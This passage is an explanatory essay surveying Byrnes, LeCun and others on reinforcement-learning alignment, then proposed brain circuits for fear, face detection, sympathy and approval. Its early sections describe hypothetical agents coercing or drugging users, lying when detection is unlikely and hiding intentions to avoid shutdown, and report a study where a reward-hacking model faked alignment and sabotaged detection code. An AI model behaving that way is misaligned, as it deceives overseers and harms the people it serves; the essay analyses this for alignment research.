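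Byrnes replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could threaten to kill them unless they exercised, and drug them at night. It could also attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years' time could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner. Rewarding the user's reported satisfaction is no safer. The agent could force the user to give positive reports, because a report is only a signal to it, unlike the approval people want from those they admire.

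The second level of optimization doesn't change his view. He imagines a user with one button for "good" and another for "bad", and a small learning system that uses the button presses to set the weights on 100 measurements of the world. If every setting of those weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, no clever way of choosing among them will make it safe.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct an agent once it is very capable. Reinforcement learning developers normally train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. In one boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course, which a programmer can fix by rewarding the right route. But an agent that plans well will prepare for the possibility of being switched off, and might hide its intentions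 until nobody can stop it. Silver and Sutton are probably right about agents that can't anticipate correction, but their argument is much weaker for the superhuman agents their paper is mainly about.

One could also limit the agent to rewards within, say, the next hour. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied MONA, a method that optimizes an agent only for short-term results and leaves people to judge whether each step will be useful later. An agent trained this way has less to gain from a long scheme. Byrnes accepts this, but he thinks AGI will probably need long-term goals, and Silver and Sutton present such goals as one of their design's main attractions.

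### Learning not to get caught

All the rewards discussed so far depend only on what the agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls these behaviorist rewards, after the school of psychology that studied behavior and ignored thoughts. They include game scores and the reward models that developers fit to human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Other rewards also depend on what is going on inside the agent. Curiosity is one, because it depends on what the agent has yet to learn, and Byrnes thinks human social drives are another.

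*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) is Byrnes's argument that such rewards teach an agent to avoid getting caught. A penalty for lying can only follow the lies that someone detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point, detection costs it 5, and p is the probability of detection:

expected reward for lying = 1 − 5p

If a lie earns +1 when supervisors miss it and −4 when they catch it, and they catch 90% of lies, the average reward for lying is −3.5. An agent that treated all lies alike would stop. But a capable agent can learn to distinguish them. Its critic will learn a negative value for lies that people catch and a positive one for lies that they miss, and the agent will then lie whenever it estimates that its chance of being caught is below 20%. A penalty of 50 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero. Each time the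 agent is caught, it also gets better at estimating that chance.

Supervisors could set traps by giving the agent chances to misbehave that only look safe, then punish it when it takes them. Byrnes supports this as a test but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. A prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts learns which plans fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot breaks out and he finds the guards gone and the gate open, he will walk out.

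Byrnes points out that game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, for example that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. This is his answer to some people's hope that training will favor "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody can tell" because the first is simpler. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that the reward function could become more capable along with the agent, perhaps with AI assistants to help the supervisors. Byrnes concedes that this might prevent an agent from gradually drifting into worse deceptions. But the assistants would still miss some deceptions, and if trained the same way, they might be scheming too.

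The argument is more conclusive about which motive the reward favors than about which motive training will produce. Byrnes says it isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy. One commenter on the post, who wants to use MONA, thought part of it supported "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". That criticism seems fair, since an agent could happen to be kind early on, earn reward for it and become kinder still. Byrnes answers in his July 2026 post that training would probably produce "I want the supervisor to smile" rather than "I want to be nice", because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward and predicts it better.

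### Evidence from trained systems

Specification gaming is common in practice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a graduate student used simulated evolution to produce players of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The winning player made moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, so it won by default. This did no harm because the player had access only to the game.

Language models provide more recent evidence. Anthropic had already studied, in a controlled setting, how specification gaming might develop into more concerning behavior. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) extended this work to real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. This information came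 either from extra training documents written for the purpose or from the model's instructions. They then rewarded the model for passing tests on tasks that were vulnerable to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on human preferences about ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A stranger remedy, describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions, worked better. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

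These results support Byrnes's view that an agent learns whatever its reward measures, and that good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another. The effect of the instructions is harder to fit into his account, because the reward was the same in both cases. The wider misbehavior must therefore have depended on how the model interpreted cheating. The model had probably learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, and generalized accordingly. A brain-like AGI that hadn't learned its behavior by imitating human text might not make this connection, for better or worse. The researchers also told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would discover this on their own.

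Byrnes sharply distinguishes such models from brain-like AGI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that the only two practical ways for an AI to achieve impressive things are to imitate people or to search for actions that bring about what it wants. An AI that imitates people inherits some human decency, but search turns a mild aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, which could mean drugging them. He believes that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will have to come from search.

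One reader replied that developers are increasingly using reinforcement learning on language models, which makes the claim about imitation less certain. The reader added that a model built on human text might keep human-like goals as it became more capable. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs are sealed in a box for centuries and are expected to have developed new sciences by the time it is opened. Something in the box would have to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only the ideas' consequences could guide that selection. The influence of the original human text would fade as new ideas accumulated. This is plausible over centuries, but it doesn't show how much decency would remain after the first few years.

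He also rejects the idea that laws and markets would restrain a callous AGI, because AGIs may one day be numerous and capable enough to manage without people.

### LeCun's case for guardrails

LeCun thinks engineers can solve these problems as they build. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes "objective-driven AI", in which an agent chooses its actions by minimizing a task objective and a set of guardrail objectives together. The task objective measures how far the agent is from its goal, and the guardrails are immutable terms that ensure safety. The agent would have to take its guardrails into account in every plan, whereas developers can only train a language model toward good answers.

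LeCun has kept to this position. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, and named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails he would build in. He has also compared AI with the turbojet, which engineers made reliable through long refinement without first developing a complete theory of its safety.

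Guardrails of this sort look most promising when a sensor can check them. LeCun's paper mentions extreme heat and the use of dangerous tools, and a robot could measure both fairly well. Empathy needs something like the classifier, with all its problems. Adding the terms together is also a problem. If a plan adds 10 to the total cost by injuring someone but lowers the task cost by 12, the agent will choose it. Builders could make the guardrail an absolute limit instead, but the agent would still have to recognize injuries in its predictions.

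*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary written soon after his paper, describes another advantage. Because the agent plans explicitly, people who understood its world model could read each plan and check it for catastrophes before the agent acted. Safety work would then resemble testing self-driving cars, with simulations and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The commentary also warns that a powerful agent could learn to evade the checks, and that the modules might not keep to their separate roles during training. Careful checking would also be expensive, and everyone who used such systems would have to pay for it. Byrnes responded that reading the world model looks extraordinarily hard, though it would be even harder in other designs. He thought it more important to influence what the agent is trying to do.

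Several readers of Byrnes's critique of LeCun proposed changes to the design. One suggested replacing perceived joy with a prediction of how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and free from manipulation. This deals with the heroin scene, since hardly anyone today would approve of it. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's version is easy to improve, but we wouldn't necessarily have strong reason to trust an improved version. The agent would still be searching for outcomes that a learned model overrates. Another reader suggested learning human feelings from video of people's body language, without relying mainly on labels. Byrnes answered that a network trained to predict video only predicts video, and that getting ratings of feelings out of it would still require labeled examples.

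A more technical reply was that Byrnes had the classifier's input wrong, because the Intrinsic Cost receives the world model's latent variables, the internal numbers that represent the situation, rather than raw pixels. A film of happy people might then look quite different to the classifier from happy people in the room. Byrnes accepted that this could make the classifier's errors less severe, but he expected it to make labeling much harder, because latent variables also reflect how the agent is thinking about what it sees. If someone feels physically well but is miserable, the label should perhaps depend on which of the two the agent is thinking about, and no rater can tell that from a list of numbers.

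Freezing the module causes another problem, because the world model keeps learning. Suppose a variable represents a person's pain when the builders freeze the Intrinsic Cost, and further learning then changes the variable's meaning. The module would still react to it as if it represented pain. Roman Leventov suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. He would also slow the world model's learning so much that its higher levels hardly changed over five years, giving the safeguards and people time to keep up. That might work, but such an agent could hardly develop new sciences, and a faster-learning competitor would soon overtake it.

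The human brain somehow copes with the same difficulty. A child's concepts change enormously while the innate drives stay much the same, yet most children come to care when someone else is hurt. Byrnes guesses that the human reward function would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that only some of them matter for AGI, but nobody yet knows what those lines are.

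## How innate circuits could respond to learned concepts

Suppose a student's friend Jun tells him that Xiu thinks he's cute, and he feels a rush of pleasure. Xiu isn't in the room, and the student would be just as pleased to read this in a text message. His pleasure comes from a belief, which is a pattern of activity in his cortex built from things he has learned, such as who Xiu is, what "cute" means, and whether Jun is reliable. If the wish to be liked is innate, a circuit in his hypothalamus or brainstem must somehow respond to that pattern.

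Byrnes, who uses this example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), calls this the symbol grounding problem. In his view, the cortex stores knowledge as a vast number of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes can't wire the entry for "Xiu likes me" to a reward circuit, because nobody is born with that entry and it will form in different neurons in different people. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates the right answer. Byrnes points out in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that something in the brain has to compute this signal.

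LeCun's Intrinsic Cost has the same problem. Engineers would have to write it before the agent had learned anything, so they couldn't know which of the agent's internal numbers would later represent a person in pain.

### From spiders to the thought of spiders

Fear of spiders illustrates Byrnes's proposed solution. People get nervous when a spider runs across the floor, and also when someone tells them there is one behind them. Byrnes thinks the brain learns the second reaction from the first.

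The process starts with a crude innate detector. The superior colliculus, a small midbrain structure that receives visual signals, might respond to the way a spider scuttles. It would sometimes react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sat still. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* explains why the Steering Subsystem needs its own visual processing. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, usually a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex may also learn to represent such blobs, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so.

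When the detector fires, it triggers an alarm reaction and redirects attention. The eyes and head turn toward the spider, and the cortex has to switch from any earlier thought, such as a daydream about Taylor Swift, to processing what is in view.

A short-term predictor then learns which thoughts go with the alarm. Byrnes describes this small learning circuit in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, and it has three connections:

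| Connection | What it carries | In the spider case |
|---|---|---|
| Context (input) | Many signals from the cortex, relevant or not | Thoughts of spiders, cobwebs, this corner of the basement |
| Output | A forecast of the innate reaction | An early call for alarm |
| Supervisor (training signal) | The reaction the brainstem actually produced, a fraction of a second later | The alarm itself |

The circuit strengthens its connections from inputs that tend to be active just before the alarm. This is supervised learning, which is usually faster than learning from reward because the training signal gives the correct output, not just a score.

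Finally, the predictor's output can trigger the alarm by itself. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the brainstem detects no spider but reacts according to the prediction. The person's heart now races at the word "spider". No gene specifies the word, and the same circuit could have learned to respond to its equivalent in any other language. Golfers who have been hit by a ball enough times after hearing "Fore!" may learn to flinch at the word in much the same way.

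### Why learning has to switch on and off

The attention step prevents the predictor from learning the wrong lesson. In the simplest rule of this kind, the output is a weighted sum of the active thoughts, and each weight changes in proportion to the error:

output = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η × (supervisor − output) × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if thought i is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, and η (eta) is the learning rate. In this example, η is 0.5, all the weights start at zero, and a full alarm counts as 1. If a spider appears twice while the person keeps daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the weight on Taylor Swift rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, and the weight on spiders stays at zero. If attention moves to the spider each time, the weight on spiders rises to 0.75 instead.

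Now suppose the person imagines a spider on two evenings. No detector fires, so if the brainstem signals no alarm, the supervisor is 0. With the learning rate at 0.5, the weight on spiders falls to 0.375 and then to about 0.19, and most of the fear is gone. If the rate is zero during imagination, the weight stays at 0.75. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while the person attends to what is in front of them, but keeps making predictions the rest of the time. Shutting off learning completely may be too simple, since therapists can reduce a phobia by having patients imagine the thing they fear, which suggests that the brain learns something from imagination.

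Byrnes argues that attention jumps around within fractions of a second and that people overestimate how continuously they see, as experiments on change blindness show. This is his reply to the objection that we remain aware of our surroundings while we daydream. He suggests that the predictors may be clusters of neurons in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum, and that the chemical messenger acetylcholine may help control both attention and learning, but he says he doesn't know the details. He regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid" and is somewhat less sure of the attention mechanism.

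Goslings may be a more extreme case. They follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, and that the predictor's learning rate then drops permanently to zero. The predictor would then have the same weakness as a frozen Intrinsic Cost, because the gosling's other representations keep changing, as one reader pointed out.

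Byrnes is unsure whether such changes really cause trouble in animals. If they do, he sees no easy fix, because nothing would remain to check the predictor against. A rule such as "if 95% sure this is mother, become 100% sure" might help the predictor keep recognizing her, or the predictor might drift until the circuit responds to noise. The spider predictor can still be checked because real spiders keep triggering the innate detector throughout life. An AGI's social predictors would probably need a similar lasting check.

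### Detectors for other people

Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, whether they mate with them, fight them or feed them. Byrnes infers that they have innate detectors for their own kind. In people, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and a human way of walking. He proposes that the detectors all turn on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A short-term predictor learns which thoughts accompany the signal, and can later turn it on when nobody is there.

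This would explain part of what happens when Jun mentions Xiu. The student's thought of Xiu resembles thoughts he has had while with her, so the predictor turns on the signal. But the signal indicates only that he has a person in mind. The innate circuit also has to detect that Xiu feels warmly toward him, so Byrnes needs a further mechanism for reading another person's feelings.

A detector for eye contact would be especially useful because someone who looks you in the eye is almost certainly thinking about you, whereas someone you hear in the next room may not be.

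Young children's fear of strangers shows how detectors and a predictor might work together. When an unfamiliar adult comes close, the detectors fire and the brainstem reacts with fear by default, which the predictor learns to expect. Then the adult stays and brings out a toy, and nothing bad happens. The brainstem's fear reaction subsides, and the predictor learns from this too. On the next visit the detectors fire as before, but the predictor now predicts safety, and the brainstem follows that prediction. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in applying the model, without committing to it as an account of real children.

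### Evidence from newborns

Newborn babies prefer to look at face-like patterns, even ones as simple as two dark spots above a third. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review of the evidence, reports that the preference appears within minutes of birth, and also in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* cites similar results from infant monkeys, which reacted more strongly to pictures of monkeys and people than to pictures of objects, even though they had been raised without seeing any faces.

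In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a theory of infant face perception that anticipates much of Byrnes's scheme. As *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes it, newborns have an innate mechanism below the cortex, Conspec, that detects the rough geometry of a face and directs the baby's gaze to it. A cortical mechanism, Conlearn, learns from what the baby then sees. Conspec doesn't include any reward or explain why babies come to care about the people they look at.

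Newborns may be responding to top-heavy patterns rather than to faces as such. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which they preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not the patterns looked like faces. This may be because the part of the retina that handles the upper visual field is more sensitive. A fair test therefore needs an upside-down face pattern, which matches the original in brightness and detail, and an asymmetric one, which separates a preference for faces from a preference for symmetry or top-heaviness. The distinction may not matter much for Byrnes's purposes, because if most of the top-heavy things near a newborn are faces, a preference for top-heavy patterns could still train a predictor to recognize people.

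The preference could also be a rudimentary detector for eye contact. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* raises the possibility that it evolved to detect the shading of a face looking at the observer, and that traces of it still work in adults.

Byrnes is wary of newborn studies. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he asks whether the reported behavior is real, whether the baby could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. Two respected books state as fact that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb. The preference for faces minutes after birth is harder to attribute to learning than most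 findings are, but looking behavior alone can't reveal which circuit controls it.

### The superior colliculus

Recordings from monkeys give more direct evidence about location. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons while monkeys sorted photographs of faces, line drawings, simple face-like patterns, eye-like patterns and geometric shapes. Of these, 216 responded to the images, and they responded fastest to the face-like patterns, which were three dark blobs on a bright oval. Blurring the images made no difference, as expected of a crude detector.

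Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that neurons in the superior colliculus responded more strongly to faces within 50 milliseconds of an image appearing, well before the face-selective areas of the cortex did. The researchers could tell faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy from the neurons' activity. The version that Krauzlis and the same colleagues published in *Neuron* (2024) gives the time as 40 milliseconds.

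The team then temporarily shut down the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay between the eye and the visual cortex, and the superior colliculus almost stopped responding to images. According to The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, this surprised the researchers, who had expected the signal to come straight from the retina. Since no known connection runs directly from the relay to the superior colliculus, they concluded that the signal must pass through the primary visual cortex.

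This result is awkward for Byrnes. He gave the Steering Subsystem its own visual processing because genes can't rely on what a learning cortex will represent, yet the fast face signal seems to pass through the cortex. The experiment doesn't refute him, because the shutdown removed nearly all visual responses, not just those to faces, so the superior colliculus might receive ordinary visual information from the cortex and pick out the faces itself. The primary visual cortex also forms a map of the visual field, which an innate circuit could perhaps use without depending on what each neuron has learned. Nobody has shown that either explanation is right.

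These neurons may not be specialized for faces, either. *Saccadic "inhibition" unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* cites evidence that neurons in the superior colliculus respond more to objects in general than to visual noise, so the structure may be a general object detector. The monkeys had presumably seen faces all their lives, so the neurons' preferences could be partly learned. Krauzlis suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. That would fit Conspec, but testing it would require recordings from very young animals. Byrnes warns against accepting papers on innate visual detectors uncritically, and he isn't certain that the superior colliculus is the right place to look. A neighboring structure might do some or all of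 the detection.

The latest recordings suggest that this system may detect more than the presence of a face. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found two largely separate groups of neurons, one that quickly responds more strongly to threatening expressions and another that responds more strongly to fearful ones after a delay. An innate circuit that received these signals would have some information about another animal's mood before any learned concept was involved.

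### Are some concepts innate?

The symbol grounding problem is only this hard if the cortex starts without useful concepts. Byrnes thinks it does, and that the striatum and cerebellum do too. He calls this "learning from scratch", meaning that their output is no more useful to the animal than random output until they have learned something. He doesn't mean that they are blank slates, since their learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates can all be innate.

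Byrnes has several reasons for this assumption. The cortex looks broadly similar throughout, yet it handles vision, language and planning, much as one kind of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music. Some brain areas also seem to mix their inputs at random before passing them on, which would force later stages to learn what the mixtures mean. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of the cells thought to do this. Specifying even one yes-or-no choice for each cell would take more than six gigabytes, while the human genome holds less than one. Byrnes is most persuaded by the satisfying explanations of psychology he keeps finding under this assumption, but that is weaker evidence because he judges which explanations are satisfying.

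Many psychologists disagree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that natural selection gave the mind specialized modules, and in the "core knowledge" tradition Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants begin with some grasp of objects, number and other agents. One commenter on *The brain as a universal learning machine* argues for modules on the grounds that the same tasks use much the same brain regions in different people, and even in different species. The reply cites ferrets with experimentally rewired brains, people who learned to see through a device on the tongue, and blind people whose visual areas learned echolocation. These cases show that cortex can take on unexpected work, but they don't show that it had no useful structure to begin with. The shared locations don't settle the question either, because regions could end up in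 the same places if the same inputs arrive there.

One reader of Byrnes's chapter on predictors suggested a compromise in which genes set some of a predictor's starting connections, so that it works slightly at birth and improves with use. The reader doubted that the brainstem alone could guide a newborn opossum, after less than two weeks in the womb, to one of the 13 teats in its mother's pouch. Byrnes answered that infant rats without a cortex apparently suckle normally. He also mentioned some fruit fly neurons whose inputs might let them do better than chance from birth. He would still bet against the compromise for humans, but he thinks it would change little even if it were right, because nearly all of an adult's concepts would still be learned and the learning would still need a training signal.

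Alex Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. The theory holds that human values grow out of fairly simple rewards and a lifetime of learning. Turner accepts that the cortex learns, but goes further in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), arguing that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, about cheating on a partner or about a person of higher status. Genes could build a detector for cute faces, since the nerve cells from the retina have predictable positions.

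Turner argues against the idea that genes could find the concept of a person because it always forms in roughly the same place relative to simpler visual concepts. He says that people born blind care about others even though their brains develop a very different layout. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

A critic replied that Turner left out evolutionary history. The older circuits existed before the cortex expanded, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body that those circuits control. Merely thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear chemistry. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked what evidence showed that genes had meaningful access to abstract concepts.

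With Byrnes's predictors, both could be partly right. Genes can't locate the concept of a spider or a person, but they can supply a signal that trains a predictor to find it. The predictor then responds to a thought that no gene could have specified. This works only for concepts that regularly coincide with something an innate circuit can detect. It may work for spiders and people, but it is much harder to see how it could work for sunk costs.

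*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from the standpoint of behavior genetics. But heritable values would not by themselves show that genes can act on learned concepts, because two people with different innate sensitivities to faces or voices could learn different values from similar childhoods. A commenter on the critique estimated that describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions of lines of pseudocode, far more than describing the innate reward circuitry, given that people have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses.

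### What each view implies for a machine

If Byrnes is right, engineers who wanted to copy human social motives would need to supply the detectors, the training signals and the rules for switching learning on and off, and the AGI would learn the concepts from experience. Nobody has found these detectors, signals and rules yet, so Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the social circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem before anyone works out how the cortex models the world. He says far more research currently goes into the cortex.

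If some social concepts are innate, copying the reward circuits into an untrained learner would miss part of the human mechanism. Engineers would also have to build in those concepts, perhaps including "agent" or "fair share". But a built-in concept would have a known location, so the reward function could refer to it directly. This would make grounding easier for those concepts, though not for the many that the AGI learned later.

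Turner's view suggests that looking for a circuit devoted to kindness may be a mistake, and that researchers would do better to study how simple rewards and ordinary experience lead most people to care about others. This would be encouraging if the process is robust, since engineers wouldn't need to reproduce much innate detail. But they would have to find out which features of a human life the process depends on. Turner also allows that the genome may have solved the access problem, in a way that engineers may or may not be able to copy.

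Engineers, unlike evolution, can stop a trained system, search it for the concept they want and connect a reward to it. Byrnes doubts that this will be enough, for the same reasons he doubts people could check LeCun's agent by reading its world model. Some learned knowledge may be hard to describe, such as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, and there could be millions of entries to examine, any of which could change after being inspected.

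## A proposed brain circuit for sympathy and the wish for approval

A predictor that recognizes people can signal to the brainstem that the student is thinking about Xiu, but not whether Xiu is pleased with him. Byrnes has probably offered the most explicit answer to this second problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes a set of connected cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". He published the idea in 2024 and reworked its central steps in May 2026. He argues that this one circuit makes people both care how others feel and want to be liked.

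### Reading another person's feelings

The proposal starts with interoception, the sense of one's own body, such as a racing heart, pain or warmth. The cortex learns a model of these feelings, which normally has to match the body's signals. Attention can relax this requirement. Someone looking at a swamp can picture a singer's new dress because some visual areas briefly stop matching what the eyes see. Byrnes thinks the model of bodily feelings likewise briefly stops matching the body's signals whenever we notice another person.

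Suppose Zoe comes into the room looking stressed. In Byrnes's account, five things follow within a fraction of a second:

1. An innate detector responds to her face or voice and sets off the "social attention reflex". (This is his newer name for the "thinking of a conspecific" signal.)
2. The reflex draws attention to Zoe and away from the observer's own body.
3. The model of bodily feeling, now free of the body's reports, settles on whatever best fits the rest of the observer's thoughts. Those thoughts are about Zoe, so it represents stress.
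4. A short-term predictor that learned to recognize stress from the observer's own case responds to this pattern.
5. A gate in the Steering Subsystem, open only during the reflex, lets the predictor's output through as information about someone else.

The predictor in step 4 learns only while people attend to their own bodies. It can then compare the cortex's unlabeled patterns with the body's real state and learn which pattern means stress. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers train to find a concept inside a neural network. Learning at other times would teach it false associations, because a reader absorbed in a novel, for example, may represent the hero's intense rage while feeling only mild anger or none.

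The cortex also has to connect Zoe's appearance with a feeling, and Byrnes thinks it learns to do this from the observer's own experience. People notice that they smile when they are pleased, so their world model links smiling with pleasure. When they later see Zoe smile, the same link brings pleasure to mind. This would explain why people often wrongly assume that others feel as they do. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game, hears that the adult doesn't care, and beams anyway. The boy finds the game thrilling, so his brain attaches the thrill to anyone who watches.

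The brain must keep this reading of Zoe's state separate from the observer's own reaction to her. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, the observer may tense up as she approaches even when she is relaxed. Byrnes therefore proposes at least two predictors for the same bodily state. One uses sights and sounds to predict the observer's own stress, and the other uses the model of bodily feeling and can detect Zoe's stress.

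The scheme works only for feelings. If an observer works out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that information, because nothing in it represents saxophones. But it does have innate signals for arousal, pain and pleasure, so it can use a predictor's output about those. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't respond directly to what someone else sees or thinks. He also warns that the process isn't empathy in the everyday sense, since the thought of Zoe only has to bring up the concept of stress for an instant, without the observer imagining being her or feeling her stress.

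### From feeling to reward

Once the Steering Subsystem has an estimate of how pleased the other person is, two more signals turn it into a reward. The first is whether the observer sees that person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's pain unpleasant, and the reverse is true for an enemy. The second is arousal, the brief jump in alertness on noticing something important. Someone may feel equally friendly toward a boss and a neighbor but react more strongly to the boss's mood, because more is at stake.

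Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram and gives no equation. A simplified formula, meant only as an illustration, is:

reward = C × A × F × P

C is 1 if the social attention reflex is active and 0 if it isn't. A is arousal, from 0 to 1. F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and P runs from −1 for great displeasure to +1 for great pleasure, as the observer perceives it. The numbers below are invented, and C is 1 throughout.

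| Other person | A | F | Reward if they seem pleased (P = 0.8) | Reward if they seem displeased (P = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Neighbor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Rival | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.24 | 0.24 |

The observer likes the boss and the neighbor equally but finds the boss's pleasure three times as rewarding. The rival's displeasure is also rewarding, which is schadenfreude. Real arousal probably does more than multiply. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

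How the brain sets F is largely an open question. Byrnes suggests that people who regularly bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, gradually shift toward "friend", but he expects many other influences. He models F on hunger. In the hypothalamus, one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and a neighboring group is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Together they produce a continuous scale, but each also has its own effects. For example, the hunger neurons raise pain tolerance, and the fullness neurons raise sex drive. "Friend" and "enemy" could correspond to a similar pair of neuron groups.

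Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) lists five ways in which sympathy can fail, and each corresponds to a term in the formula. The observer may not think about the sufferer, or may notice the sufferer's deformity without reacting to them as a person, and in both cases C is 0. The observer may see the sufferer as an enemy, which makes F negative, or as unimportant, which makes A small. Or the observer may wrongly believe the sufferer is fine, which is an error in P. The circuit can also respond where it shouldn't, as when a child worries about a teddy bear's feelings.

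A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so the circuit rewards looking away as well as helping. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention than that they look away. He suggests that they do so because they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, because anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and because of love and other drives. If so, sympathy alone wouldn't make someone reliably kind.

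### Why the same circuit rewards approval

Wanting Zoe to be happy is different from wanting her to be happy with you. Byrnes now thinks the second wish results from when the circuit fires, and doesn't need an extra detector for what her feelings are about. He once thought it was a separate innate drive.

When Zoe looks an observer in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about them. Eye contact is also one of the strongest triggers of the observer's social attention reflex, and it raises their arousal, so C is 1 and A is high. Much the same happens when Zoe faces them in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". The circuit therefore reacts most strongly to Zoe's feelings when they are likely to be about the observer.

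In these moments, the critic usually credits the thought that Zoe is pleased with me. Over many such encounters, the person comes to want to be liked. The circuit sometimes fires while the other person is thinking about something else, such as when one sees a friend laughing across the street. From those moments, the critic learns to value the friend's happiness itself.

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups:

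| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with them |

These are names for groups of situations in a person's life, and the brain doesn't need a separate circuit for each. A fifth motive, the wish to be feared, does need its own circuit in Byrnes's scheme. It would detect another person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure, and would lead people to seek dominance.

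The arousal term also predicts whose approval people want most. Byrnes used to think they wanted it from people they admired. He now thinks they want it from people with whom an encounter feels important, even if they don't admire them, such as a boss they merely like. He mentions a nine-year-old boy who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old who visited regularly adored him. The boy presumably admired his parents too, so the example fits both views, and Byrnes admits that their predictions overlap.

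Short-term predictors respond to thoughts, so praise can also be rewarding later, as when someone realizes an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment.

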